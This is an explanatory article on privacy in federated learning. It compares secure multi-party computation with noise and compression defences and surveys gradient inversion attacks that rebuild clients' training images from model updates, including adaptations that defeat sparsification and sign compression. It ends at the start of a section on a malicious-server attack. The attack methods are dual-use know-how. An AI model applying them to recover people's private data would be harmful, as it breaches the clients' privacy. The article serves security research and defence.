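# Protecting model updates in federated learning: secure multi-party computation compared with perturbation and quantisation

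## What clients send in federated learning and who might read it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many clients, which may be phones or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines these model updates into a new shared model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method and its name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phone keyboards and photo collections in mind, where the useful training data includes passwords and private messages.

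The data stays with the client, but the update depends on the data. A server that reads the update can sometimes reconstruct the original images or text, which researchers call gradient inversion. Clients can alter their updates before sending them, either by adding random noise (perturbation) or by storing each number in only a few bits (quantisation). Alternatively, they can use secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only the result. Comparing these defences requires knowing exactly what a client sends and who might want to read it.

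*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a cross-device setting, where the clients are phones or other small devices, from a cross-silo setting, where they are organisations. A cross-device round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and any one device will probably take part only once. Cross-silo training involves perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, which take part in round after round. So a server may hold only one update from a given phone, but it accumulates a long series from each hospital.

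### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed is federated averaging. A round begins when the server picks a random group of available clients and sends them the current weights, w. (Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.) Client k sets its own copy, wₖ, equal to w. It then divides its data into small batches and, for each batch b, computes

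wₖ ← wₖ − η ∇ℓ(wₖ; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions on the batch are. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it makes the predictions a little better. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A client may go through its data several times before it replies.

Suppose client k holds nₖ training examples and the clients in the round hold n between them. The server then takes the weighted average

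w ← Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

so that a client with more data counts for more. The server can reach the same result from the changes alone. Writing Δₖ = wₖ − w for client k's model update, the new weights are w + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ.

Suppose a single weight starts the round at 0.40. A client with 100 examples trains it to 0.60, and a client with 300 examples trains it to 0.44. The average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.48. If the clients send only their changes, 0.20 and 0.04, the server computes 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04, which is also 0.48.

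Many papers call Δₖ a gradient too. If the client takes one step over all its data, Δₖ differs from the gradient only by the factor −η. After several steps, Δₖ combines gradients computed at slightly different weights. Clients take the extra steps because communication is slow, and McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient per round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, still needed 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million phones contributing altogether.

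The server needs only the weighted sum of the updates to compute the average. In the plain algorithm, it sees every update because each client sends its Δₖ separately and the server adds them up. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but the server still sees each update because it decrypts what arrives.

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that federated learning still requires "some trust of the server". They argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, will usually contain much less, and need not be kept once the server has applied it. These points are true, but the first only sets an upper limit, and the last depends on the operator deleting the update. McMahan and colleagues also noted that if a language model represents text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the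 user has typed.

### Who the adversary might be

The mildest adversary in the literature is a semi-honest server, also called honest-but-curious, which follows the protocol but tries to learn everything it can from the messages it receives. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, give the realistic example of an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but can store and analyse all the data that reaches it. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, assume a semi-honest server that knows the model and every transmitted update, has ample computing power, and can use public data and pretrained networks such as image denoisers to improve its reconstructions.

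A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way. It can send clients a doctored model, and Yue and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial once an attacker can tamper with the model or the gradients. It can drop some clients' updates to narrow down whose data lies behind a total. It can also announce a false total, which is a separate problem from reading the inputs. *SoK* (Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of secure aggregation, distinguishes two guarantees. "Aggregator obliviousness" means the server learns nothing beyond the sum, and "aggregate integrity" means it cannot forge the sum without the clients noticing. Protocols often provide the first without the second. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which builds on secure aggregation with one server, keeps honest clients' inputs confidential even if the server is corrupt, but it cannot ensure a correct result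 because clients receive the result only from the server.

Some MPC protocols spread the work over two or more servers, each of which receives only a random-looking piece of every update. If the servers pool their pieces, they can recover every update, so these protocols assume that the servers do not collude. The cryptography cannot enforce that assumption, which depends on who runs the servers. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), Pentyala, Golob and colleagues suggest that the two servers of a drug-screening service be run by two independent cloud providers, or by the model's owner and an independent organisation. Protocols that defend against malicious servers still need a similar assumption. The one in *PRoVeFL* (2026) requires at least one honest server, and *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) does not cover the case where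 an adversary controls both of its servers. Whether a second, independent operator is available will depend on the application. In 2019, Kairouz and colleagues wrote that a trusted non-colluding party was not a standard part of federated learning.

Malicious clients can also send crafted updates to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it, which is known as poisoning. They receive the shared model in every round they join, so they can compare successive versions for traces of other people's data. Hiding individual updates from the server makes poisoning harder to catch, because the server can't check them for anything odd.

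### Altering an update or hiding it

Perturbation and quantisation change what the server sees. Yue and colleagues describe all such methods with one function, φ, which the client applies so that the server receives φ(Δₖ) instead of the update Δₖ. In perturbation, φ adds a random number to each entry. In quantisation, it rounds each entry coarsely, in the extreme case keeping only the sign. In sparsification, a related method, it keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With any φ, the server still gets a separate message from each client, and that message depends on the client's data. The client is protected only by the information φ removes. Removing more generally makes the shared model less accurate, and an attacker can design the attack around φ. For noise, differential privacy can give a proved limit on how much one person's data could change the distribution of what the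 clients or the server release.

MPC prevents any single server from seeing a client's update Δₖ. The numbers each server receives from the client look random whatever Δₖ is, and the parties reconstruct only an output that they agreed on beforehand. In federated learning this output is usually the sum of the updates, and the protocol is then called secure aggregation. The random numbers cancel exactly, so the sum is as accurate as it would be without MPC, apart from a little rounding. MPC requires extra computation and communication, and it protects the updates only if the protocol's assumptions about who follows the rules and who colludes hold.

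MPC does not limit what the agreed output reveals. Kairouz and colleagues treat how parties compute a function and what its result reveals as separate problems, with MPC as a tool for the first and differential privacy as a tool for the second. A system can use both, as Google has done in its phone text-selection models. According to the 2024 account by Daly and colleagues, each phone added a little noise to its update, and secure aggregation then hid the individual noisy updates.

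Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware serve the same purpose. With homomorphic encryption, the server adds up encrypted updates without decrypting them. This largely preserves accuracy but requires more computation and larger messages, as the heart-disease experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) confirmed. Trusted hardware runs the computation in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Google now trains Gboard models this way, with phones uploading encrypted training data instead of updates. However, *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks from 2025 that extract secrets from such hardware given physical access to the machine.

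### Three clients and the number 14

A small example will help in following the protocols. Three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 2 for one weight of the model. The server needs only the sum, 14. (Weighting by nₖ requires nothing new. Each client multiplies its update by nₖ before it takes part, and the server divides the total by n.)

All arithmetic is modulo 32, so the only numbers are 0 to 31, and counting past 31 starts again at 0, as a clock starts again after 12. For example, 20 + 15 gives 3. Working modulo 32 allows a client to hide its number perfectly. Suppose the first client adds to its 5 a random number from 0 to 31, each equally likely. Every result from 0 to 31 is then equally likely, as it would be if the client had started from 7 or 2, so someone who sees only the result learns nothing about the 5. This would not work with ordinary real numbers, because there is no way to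 draw uniformly from all of them.

No protocol can prevent the sum itself from revealing a client's value when all the other clients share theirs with the server. In the example, if the clients that hold 7 and 2 tell the server their values, it can subtract them from 14 to find the 5. Formal guarantees allow for this. In *DisAgg* (2026), a secure aggregation protocol, a coalition of the server and a limited number of clients learns nothing about the other clients' updates beyond their sum, which is the update itself if only one other client remains.

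Real updates are fractions, often negative, and have to become integers first. The usual method is fixed-point encoding, which Pentyala and colleagues write as

encode(a) = round(a × 2^f) mod 2^ℓ

where f is the number of bits that hold the fractional part and ℓ is the total number of bits. Our modulus of 32 means that ℓ = 5. With f = 3 the clients multiply by 8, so the values 5, 7 and 2 could stand for updates of 0.625, 0.875 and 0.25. To decode, the server divides by 8 again, and 14 becomes 1.75, the correct total.

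The integers 0 to 15 stand for themselves and 16 to 31 stand for −16 to −1, so −5 is encoded as 27. If the first client's update were −0.625, the sum would be 27 + 7 + 2 = 36, which is 4 modulo 32 and decodes to 0.5. This is correct even though the running total passed 31, because only the final total has to fit between −16 and 15. If all three clients held 7, the total of 21 would be too large, and the server would read it as −11 and decode −1.375 instead of 2.625.

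Real systems leave far more room. Pentyala and colleagues use ℓ = 64 and f = 16, so 1.5 becomes 98,304 and rounding moves a number by at most about 0.000008. *CrypTen*, a software framework for MPC (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), uses the same kind of encoding. This encoding is a very fine form of quantisation, and nobody relies on the rounding for privacy.

In secure aggregation every extra bit uses phone bandwidth, so the modulus has to be kept small. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method. Each client clips its entries to a fixed range from −t to t, rounds them to one of κ evenly spaced levels, and numbers the levels from 0 to κ − 1. With n clients in the round, a modulus of nκ is always large enough for the sum. For 1,024 clients and 65,536 levels this means 26 bits per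 entry, where the value alone would need 16. Someone also has to choose t before the round starts. A small t cuts off large entries and distorts the sum, while a large t puts the levels further apart, so the client must either accept coarser rounding or send more bits.

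## How a server reconstructs training data from an update

A server that receives an update already has the starting weights it sent out, the model's architecture, and usually the loss and learning rate. To reconstruct the client's data, it can guess an input, compute the update that input would cause, and adjust the guess until the computed update matches the real one.

A model with two weights, w and b, is enough to show the method. It predicts wx + b from an input x, and its loss is ½(wx + b − y)², where y is the correct answer. If w = 0.4 and b = 0, and the client trains on one example with x = 2 and y = 1, the model predicts 0.8, an error of −0.2. The gradient for w is the error times x, or −0.4, and the gradient for b is the error itself, −0.2.

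Suppose the server has y and uses only the gradient for w. If it tries x = 1.8, it computes a gradient of −0.504. Trying 1.9 gives −0.456, which is closer, and 2 gives exactly −0.4, the gradient in the update. But x = 0.5 also gives −0.4, and a search that starts anywhere below 1.25 will end up there. The gradient for b rules out 0.5, because that input would make it −0.8 instead of −0.2. In attacks on real models, very different inputs can also produce nearly the same update, so the result depends on where the search starts and how many weights the server can compare.

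In this example the server could also have divided −0.4 by −0.2 to get x = 2 without guessing. The same division works for any fully connected layer with bias terms (the b in the example), if the update comes from a single input. With several inputs, each gradient is an average over the batch, and the division gives only a weighted mixture of the inputs. Researchers use the term "analytic" for attacks that solve for the data directly, though the better-known attacks search for it.

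### Matching the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). Their attack, DLG, starts from random data x′, computes the gradient Δ′ that this data would produce, and reduces its squared distance from the client's gradient Δ:

minimise over x′: ‖Δ′ − Δ‖²

The attacker uses gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the guessed image. DLG recovered images pixel by pixel and text word by word, though its public version attacked simple models such as LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s.

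Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues changed the objective in *Inverting Gradients* (2020):

minimise over x′: −⟨Δ′, Δ⟩ / (‖Δ′‖ ‖Δ‖) + λ TV(x′)

The first term is the negative cosine similarity of the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions. TV(x′) is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ is a constant the attacker chooses. Photographs have a lower total variation than random noise, so this term pushes the search towards natural-looking images. Attackers usually work out the label (say, "dog") beforehand from the gradients of the model's last layer, then search only for the image.

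The core of the attack has changed little since. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, still write it as minimising the squared distance between gradients. They say later attacks improved mainly by using more knowledge of what the data should look like, most recently with generative models.

### Reconstruction from obfuscated gradients

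Real clients make the search harder, because their updates combine many images and several training steps. Yue and colleagues reproduced this situation with batches of 16 photographs, 128 by 128 pixels each, and five passes over the data before the client replied. The *Inverting Gradients* attack recovered nothing recognisable from these updates, even though the client had not altered them. Yue and colleagues then tried their own attack, which they call reconstruction from obfuscated gradients (ROG). It has four steps:

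1. **Encode.** The attacker works out the label, starts from an image of random noise, and shrinks it by a factor of four in each direction.
2. **Decode.** The attacker enlarges the small image to full size again and computes the update that it would cause.
3. **Match.** The attacker adjusts the small image to bring this update closer to the client's, using DLG's squared distance, and repeats the decoding and matching until the gap is small or a set number of iterations has passed.
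4. **Enhance.** The attacker enlarges the result and cleans it up with a neural network trained to restore degraded photographs.

Each pixel of a colour image has three values, so a 128 by 128 image has 49,152 unknowns and the small 32 by 32 image has 3,072. For a batch of 16, using small images cuts the total from 786,432 to 49,152, the same as for one full-size image. Matching an update amounts to solving a large system of equations, which is easier with fewer unknowns. Shrinking the image loses little information because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. It does remove fine detail, which the network in the last step replaces with plausible detail.

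Yue and colleagues tested whether ROG needs both the small image and the network by removing one at a time. Without the network, 100 iterations gave blurry, distorted pictures with some visible structure. Without the small image, 20,000 iterations gave unrecognisable pictures, even after enhancement. With both, the attack needed about 100 iterations instead of 10,000, and its error on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, fell from 0.7 to 0.2. The team also tried trained encoders with 8,192, 2,048 and 512 unknowns. All three converged faster than a search over every pixel, but convergence slowed as the number of unknowns fell.

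These tests favoured the attacker in two ways. The team removed batch normalisation layers from the models, and it trained the enhancement network on ImageNet, which was also the source of the clients' photographs. Some of the sharpness in the final pictures therefore comes from the network's training rather than from the updates. Still, the subjects are easy to recognise, and the team reports consistent results on two larger classifiers, VGG-7 and ResNet-18. ROG also recovered images from compressed updates and, with more damage, from noisy ones.

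### Whether the attack works on modern models

LeNet is tiny by current standards, and an attack that succeeds on it may fail on the models that organisations deploy. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested gradient matching on newer image models, assuming a semi-honest server. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company with an interest in the result. However, they gave the attacker favourable conditions. In most tests, the client trained on one image for one step, and the attacker knew the label.

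They also strengthened the attack by using statistics from batch normalisation layers. Many image models contain these layers, which rescale the values passing through them by the mean and variance of the current batch. Each layer keeps a running average of these statistics, and clients often send it along with the weights. By default, the new average is 90% the old one, which the server sent out, and 10% the value from the client's batch. So if the server sent a mean of 2.0 and received 2.3, the mean of the client's batch was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. The attacker can then look for images that produce the same mean. On one version of ResNet-18, this raised the similarity score from 0.030 to 0.054, where 1 means identical images. Both scores are very low, and the researchers judged partly by eye whether a reconstruction showed anything.

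A failed attack can mean that the update doesn't contain enough information, or merely that the search got stuck. Valadi and colleagues built a probe to tell these cases apart. It follows a straight path from a noise image x₀ to the client's true image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α) x₀ + α x*

At points along the path, the researchers take a small step towards the true image and compare how much the attack's objective falls with the fall from the best of ten random steps of the same length. The probe's score, ν, is the share of comparisons in which a random step does better. An attacker starting from noise has a signal to follow when ν is near 0, but not when it is near 1. Because the probe needs the true image, it is useful for assessing a system, not for attacking one. It takes about 4,000 passes through the model, while a full attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation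 than a pass.

The table shows the results of the full attacks. Swin-T, SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T are image classifiers published since 2020. YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR detect objects in images.

| Model | Client's training | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | One photograph, 224 by 224 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | Two photographs, 224 by 224 | Almost entirely noise |
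| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | One photograph, 224 by 224 | Traces of overall colour |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | One photograph, 224 by 224 | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T, adapted to small images | One image, 32 by 32 | Accurate reconstruction |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | 16 images, 32 by 32 | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | 16 images, 32 by 32 | Nothing meaningful |
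| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR | One image, normal training | Noise or weak colour |
| YOLOv8-nano | One image, fixed normalisation statistics | Faint but visible structure |

Batch normalisation explains part of this pattern. In normal training, its statistics come from the client's own image, which makes the gradient depend on the unknown image in a more complicated way. The attack is easier if the client uses fixed statistics, as models do after training. For YOLOv8-nano, ν was 0.97 in normal training and 0.00 with fixed statistics. Batch normalisation isn't the whole explanation, because RetinaNet resisted the attack in both modes.

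The probe does not always predict whether the attack will succeed. On the 32 by 32 images, ν was only 0.09 for ViT-B/16 and 0.01 for ConvNeXt-T, yet the attack failed on both. When the researchers started the search from the true image mixed with noise, the result was about as good as the starting point, which suggests that many images fit the update about equally well. At 224 by 224, ν was 0 for every model, including those that resisted the attack, so the evidence on full-size photographs comes only from the failed attacks.

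Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one". I would not extend this conclusion far beyond the models they tested. They attacked a single target in each setting, and they note that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They did not test attackers with a generative model trained on similar images, servers that tamper with the model, or data other than images. The ROG results do not contradict theirs, since that attack targeted older kinds of model with the help of a trained network.

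### Attackers outside the study's limits

Some of the attackers that Valadi and colleagues left out do considerably better. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision transformer that clients fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a pretrained model and trains only small added matrices, so the client sends far fewer numbers, which they found makes the attack harder. Their main problem was that the reconstructed images were scrambled. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds a list of numbers, called a positional embedding, to each patch to mark where it belongs. With these embeddings frozen, an image with its patches in the wrong order could match the update nearly as well as the original.

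In one attack, the server specifies a model with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The client's update then includes gradients for these embeddings, which help the attacker put the image patches in the right places. The attacker also trains a generative model on pictures similar to the client's and searches only among images that model can produce. For single images of 32 by 32 pixels, the new embeddings raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels, cutting the squared error to about a tenth. For faces at 128 by 128 pixels, the PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 decibels, and the researchers could identify individual people in the reconstructions.

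The attack weakens quickly as clients train more before replying. PSNR was 21.0 after one training step on four images, but only 13.1 to 13.6 when each client held 16 images and took two to eight steps. An older attack without the extra embeddings reached about 14 in the same tests, although the new one did better on LPIPS. The strong results therefore apply mainly to clients that train on very few images before they reply.

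Whether this server is semi-honest is debatable. Badiya and colleagues say it is, because it announces the architecture openly, does not change the clients' training procedure and plants no hidden weights. But Valadi and colleagues require that a semi-honest server not modify the model. The server normally chooses the model, and the extra embeddings slightly improve it, so a client would have little reason to object. I think this makes the attack more worrying than one that depends on obvious tampering.

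The analytic attacks have advanced too. Valadi and colleagues excluded them partly because they typically need a server that alters the model or the training. But *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 while only observing an honestly trained network. Earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100, even with full control of the weights. The new method borrows from Luby transform codes, which rebuild lost data from mixtures of its pieces. The decoder finds a mixture with only one unknown piece, solves for it, subtracts it from the other mixtures, and repeats.

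That result makes the Swin-T test, in which a second photograph was enough to defeat the attack, less reassuring. However, the result applies when clients send one gradient per round, whereas federated averaging has them take several steps. Analytic attacks also exploit particular network structures, such as a wide fully connected layer, so an attack that works against one model may not work against another.

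For text, *TIGER* (2026) is an attack on transformer models that also assumes a semi-honest server, and the feasibility study doesn't apply to it. The evidence suggests that a large modern image model is hard to attack when it is trained for several steps on many images. That difficulty isn't a reliable privacy protection, because a server can keep the clients' updates and try again if a stronger attack appears.

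### The Swedish hospital pilot

How seriously to take the risk became a practical question in Sweden in 2022, when Region Halland, a regional healthcare provider, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They worked with AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, and asked the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) for guidance. The data were table entries such as sex, age and length of stay. The partners tested the system without real patient data.

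In its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the Swedish privacy authority IMY found a risk that the weights would "remember" personal data and pass it from one hospital to the other. It described two attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker varies the values in a made-up record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, and takes the result as a probable training record. This inference is weak, because a record can score highly without belonging to any real patient. The hospitals estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work, and would succeed only in some cases.

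IMY's *English Summary* calls the attacks "possible, albeit cumbersome". That possibility was enough for IMY to find that training the model together counted as disclosing one hospital's patient data to the other. Disclosure needs a legal basis, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY did not examine whether any exception to that secrecy applied, and it limited its conclusion to this project.

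Valadi and colleagues cite the case as an example of what can result from an uncertain risk assessment. They write that the project was not extended because IMY saw a danger of gradient inversion. IMY's report does not discuss gradient inversion, however. It describes two attacks, both by the other hospital on the finished shared model. Gradient inversion was still possible, because with only two hospitals, each can work out the other's weights from the combined weights, whether or not the server can read the updates.

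IMY did not order the project to stop. Its pilot was limited to giving guidance and ended with the report. But the finding limited the use of AI in healthcare, according to Johan Östman, a research scientist who co-wrote the feasibility study, in AI Sweden's *When will an AI model reveal your sensitive data?* (2024). Both healthcare providers then joined a successor project, LeakPro, to build software that measures how much a model leaks, including during federated training. The work finished in November 2025 and the tool is now part of Scaleout's offering, according to *LEAKPRO*, a project summary from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that paid for it. Official attitudes in Sweden have since become more favourable, according to Valadi and colleagues. An inquiry for the Swedish government, Regeringen (2026), lists federated learning as a modern privacy-enhancing technology, alongside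 differential privacy and secure multi-party computation.

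## Quantisation and sparsification: sending fewer bits

Quantisation and sparsification began as ways to save bandwidth. A client normally uses 32 bits for each entry of its update, so it sends 4 megabytes per round for a model with a million weights. Rounding the entries or leaving most of them out can reduce this to a tenth or less, often with little loss of accuracy. Shorter numbers also reduce the overhead of MPC. Because compression discards information, some researchers later credited it with protecting the client's data too.

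### Four compression methods

A uniform quantiser allows each entry only a few evenly spaced values. Let R be a scale that the client computes from the update, such as the size of its largest entry, and let s be the number of steps between 0 and R. The client replaces each entry gᵢ with

Q(gᵢ) = sign(gᵢ) × (R/s) × round(s|gᵢ| / R)

This gives 2s + 1 possible values. With s = 3 there are seven, so each entry needs 3 bits. The client also sends R once. The gradient (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −0.27, 0, −0.53).

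The third entry has vanished. If every client's value for that weight is about 0.05, every client rounds it to zero, and the server never learns that the weight should move. Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, avoided this by rounding at random. Their scale is the length of the whole vector, ‖g‖, which is 1.045 in the example. The client computes aᵢ = s|gᵢ| / ‖g‖, which lies between two whole numbers l and l + 1, and then picks one of them:

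ξᵢ = l + 1 with probability aᵢ − l, and otherwise l

Q(gᵢ) = sign(gᵢ) × ‖g‖ × ξᵢ / s

For the entry −0.3 and s = 3, a is 0.86. The client sends −0.348 with probability 0.86 and 0 with probability 0.14, which averages to −0.3. The errors therefore tend to cancel when the server combines many updates. Random rounding makes each update noisier, so training takes more steps. Alistarh and colleagues proved that a client can send about 2.8 bits per entry while at most doubling the number of steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of about 5.7. Their experiments connected GPUs within one machine, where communication was also the bottleneck. With 16 GPUs, quantisation let the image classifier AlexNet reach full accuracy 2.5 times faster.

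Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, went down to one bit. Each client sends only whether an entry is positive or negative, and the shared model takes a step of fixed size δ:

w ← w − δ sign(g)

With several clients, the server takes a majority vote on each sign and sends back one bit per weight. On ImageNet, a version with momentum (a running average of past gradients) was about 2 percentage points less accurate than well-tuned ordinary training.

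Top-k sparsification keeps exact values but sends few of them:

topₖ(g)ᵢ = gᵢ if |gᵢ| is among the k largest, and otherwise 0

The client sends the k values and their positions. The table applies all four methods to the example gradient.

| Method | What the server receives | Cosine similarity with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, −0.6) | 1 |
| Uniform quantiser, s = 3 | (0.8, −0.27, 0, −0.53) | 0.997 |
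| QSGD, s = 3, likeliest outcome | (0.70, −0.35, 0, −0.70) | 0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) | 0.96 |
| signSGD | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.84 |

### How much of the gradient survives

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For the signs it is

(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.6) / (√4 × 1.045) = 0.84

The result barely changes for vectors much longer than the four-entry example. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, however many weights the model has. Bernstein and colleagues called the square of this quantity density and used it to explain why signSGD trains well. They found that real gradients were dense throughout the training of a small image classifier, and at the start of training in a range of others.

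Training needs the direction because a small step against the compressed update lowers the loss only if the update points roughly the same way as the gradient. An attacker needs it for a different purpose. The *Inverting Gradients* attack searches for images whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity with whatever the client sent. If the client sent signs, its true images still score about 0.80, whereas a random direction in a million dimensions scores around 0.001. (Gradients from other images are not random directions, so the real margin is smaller.)

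Top-k sparsification preserves less of the update's direction. If the client keeps the largest 5% of Gaussian entries, the similarity falls to about 0.53. However, the client sends those entries exactly, and for a model with a million weights there are still 50,000 of them. That is about as many as the 49,152 unknowns Yue and colleagues solve for when they attack a batch of 16 photographs, although some of the values sent may be redundant.

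Only the combined update has to keep its direction. For a gradient with a million Gaussian entries, QSGD with s = 1 sends about 800 non-zero values, and the message's cosine similarity to the client's gradient is about 0.035. Averaging over many clients can recover the direction, but the noise may make training take far longer. The attacks below target much milder compression.

Some of what a client discards reaches the server later, because many systems use error feedback. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) recommends it for signSGD and similar methods. The client stores the difference between its gradient and the compressed version, and adds it to the next gradient. In the top-k example it would store (0, −0.3, 0.05, 0). If the second entry of the next gradient is −0.5, the stored −0.3 brings it to −0.8, which is probably large enough to send. This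 helps training, but if the same hospital takes part in every round, the server also receives much of what the hospital left out earlier, whereas a phone that takes part only once never sends what it left out.

### Compression as a defence

The idea that compression protects data goes back at least to 2019, when Zhu and colleagues tested it against their own attack, DLG, by setting the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Removing 1 to 10% of the entries made almost no difference to the reconstructed images, removing 20% left visible flaws, and removing more made them unrecognisable. Other researchers had already used error feedback to train models with more than 99% of the entries removed, so Zhu and colleagues called compression "a practical approach to avoid the deep leakage".

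Their results for quantisation were less encouraging. Storing each entry as a 16-bit number did not stop DLG, and although 8-bit integers did, they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 76.3% to 53.7%. Coarse rounding does not reliably stop even this early attack. In *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025), DLG gradually reconstructed the training data from updates that the client had rounded at random. DLG made little progress against a quantiser the researchers designed to meet a strict privacy limit.

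Yue and colleagues tested whether compression protects model updates by running ROG, the attack described in the previous section, on LeNet, again with batches of 16 photographs and five passes over the data. They compressed the updates with a 3-bit uniform quantiser, 3-bit QSGD, or top-k with 95% of the entries set to zero. In all three cases the reconstructed images looked similar to the originals.

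For signSGD they had to change the attack. The natural approach is to compare the signs of the attacker's gradient with the signs the client sent, but a sign stays constant until the entry crosses zero. Small changes to the guessed image therefore usually leave the comparison unchanged, and the search has nothing to follow. The team replaced the attacker's sign function with tanh, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1:

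minimise ‖tanh(Δ′) − sign(Δ)‖²

The reconstructed images had low contrast because the signs carry no information about size, so the team applied a standard contrast correction. The main objects and the layout of the background were then visible, even though the attacker had only one bit per weight.

These results show that reconstruction can succeed despite heavy compression, at least when the setting favours the attacker as much as ROG's tests did. Compression may still hinder weaker attacks.

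### Attackers who allow for the compression

The apparent conflict between the DLG and ROG results is partly explained by whether the attack accounts for sparsification. Suppose a client sends the top-k version of the example gradient, (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6). An attacker who guesses the client's image exactly will compute the full gradient, (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, −0.6). The squared distance between the two is 0.0925 rather than 0, so the search may move away from the correct image towards one whose gradient really does contain those zeros. The attacker can avoid this by finding the zeros in the update and setting the same entries of its own gradient to zero, which makes the distance exactly 0 for the correct image.

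Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, measured how much an attacker gains by accounting for sparsification, using the MNIST handwritten digits. When the client removed 90% of its gradient entries, the *Inverting Gradients* attack reached a PSNR of only 12.9 decibels. When the attacker removed the same entries from its own gradient, the PSNR rose to 36.1. Against a more elaborate method, which removes the smallest 75% and the largest 5% of entries, the unmodified attack reached 9.7 decibels and the adapted one 35.6. In both cases the attacker was a semi-honest server that changed only its own calculation.

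Luo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Learning to Invert, that trains a neural network to turn compressed gradients back into data, including gradients reduced to their signs. They consider it less practical because the attacker needs data from the same distribution as the client's private data.

Luo and colleagues were promoting their own defence, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the alternatives, but the adaptation is simple enough that any attacker could use it. Their defence is also a form of compression. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and keeps only its strongest components. This changes every entry, so the attacker has no untouched values to pick out. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, it held the PSNR to 12.5 decibels, compared with 19.3 for simple pruning and 23.9 for no defence.

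The researchers support the method with a theorem that raises the upper bound on the distance between an attacker's estimate and the true gradient. A privacy guarantee would require a lower bound, because an estimate can be close to the true gradient even when the upper bound is large. The evidence for this defence therefore rests on the attacks the researchers tried.

### ARES and a server that chooses the weights

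ROG assumes a semi-honest server. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious server that replaces the model's weights and biases before sending it to clients. The server does not change the architecture, because clients usually agree on that in advance and might notice.

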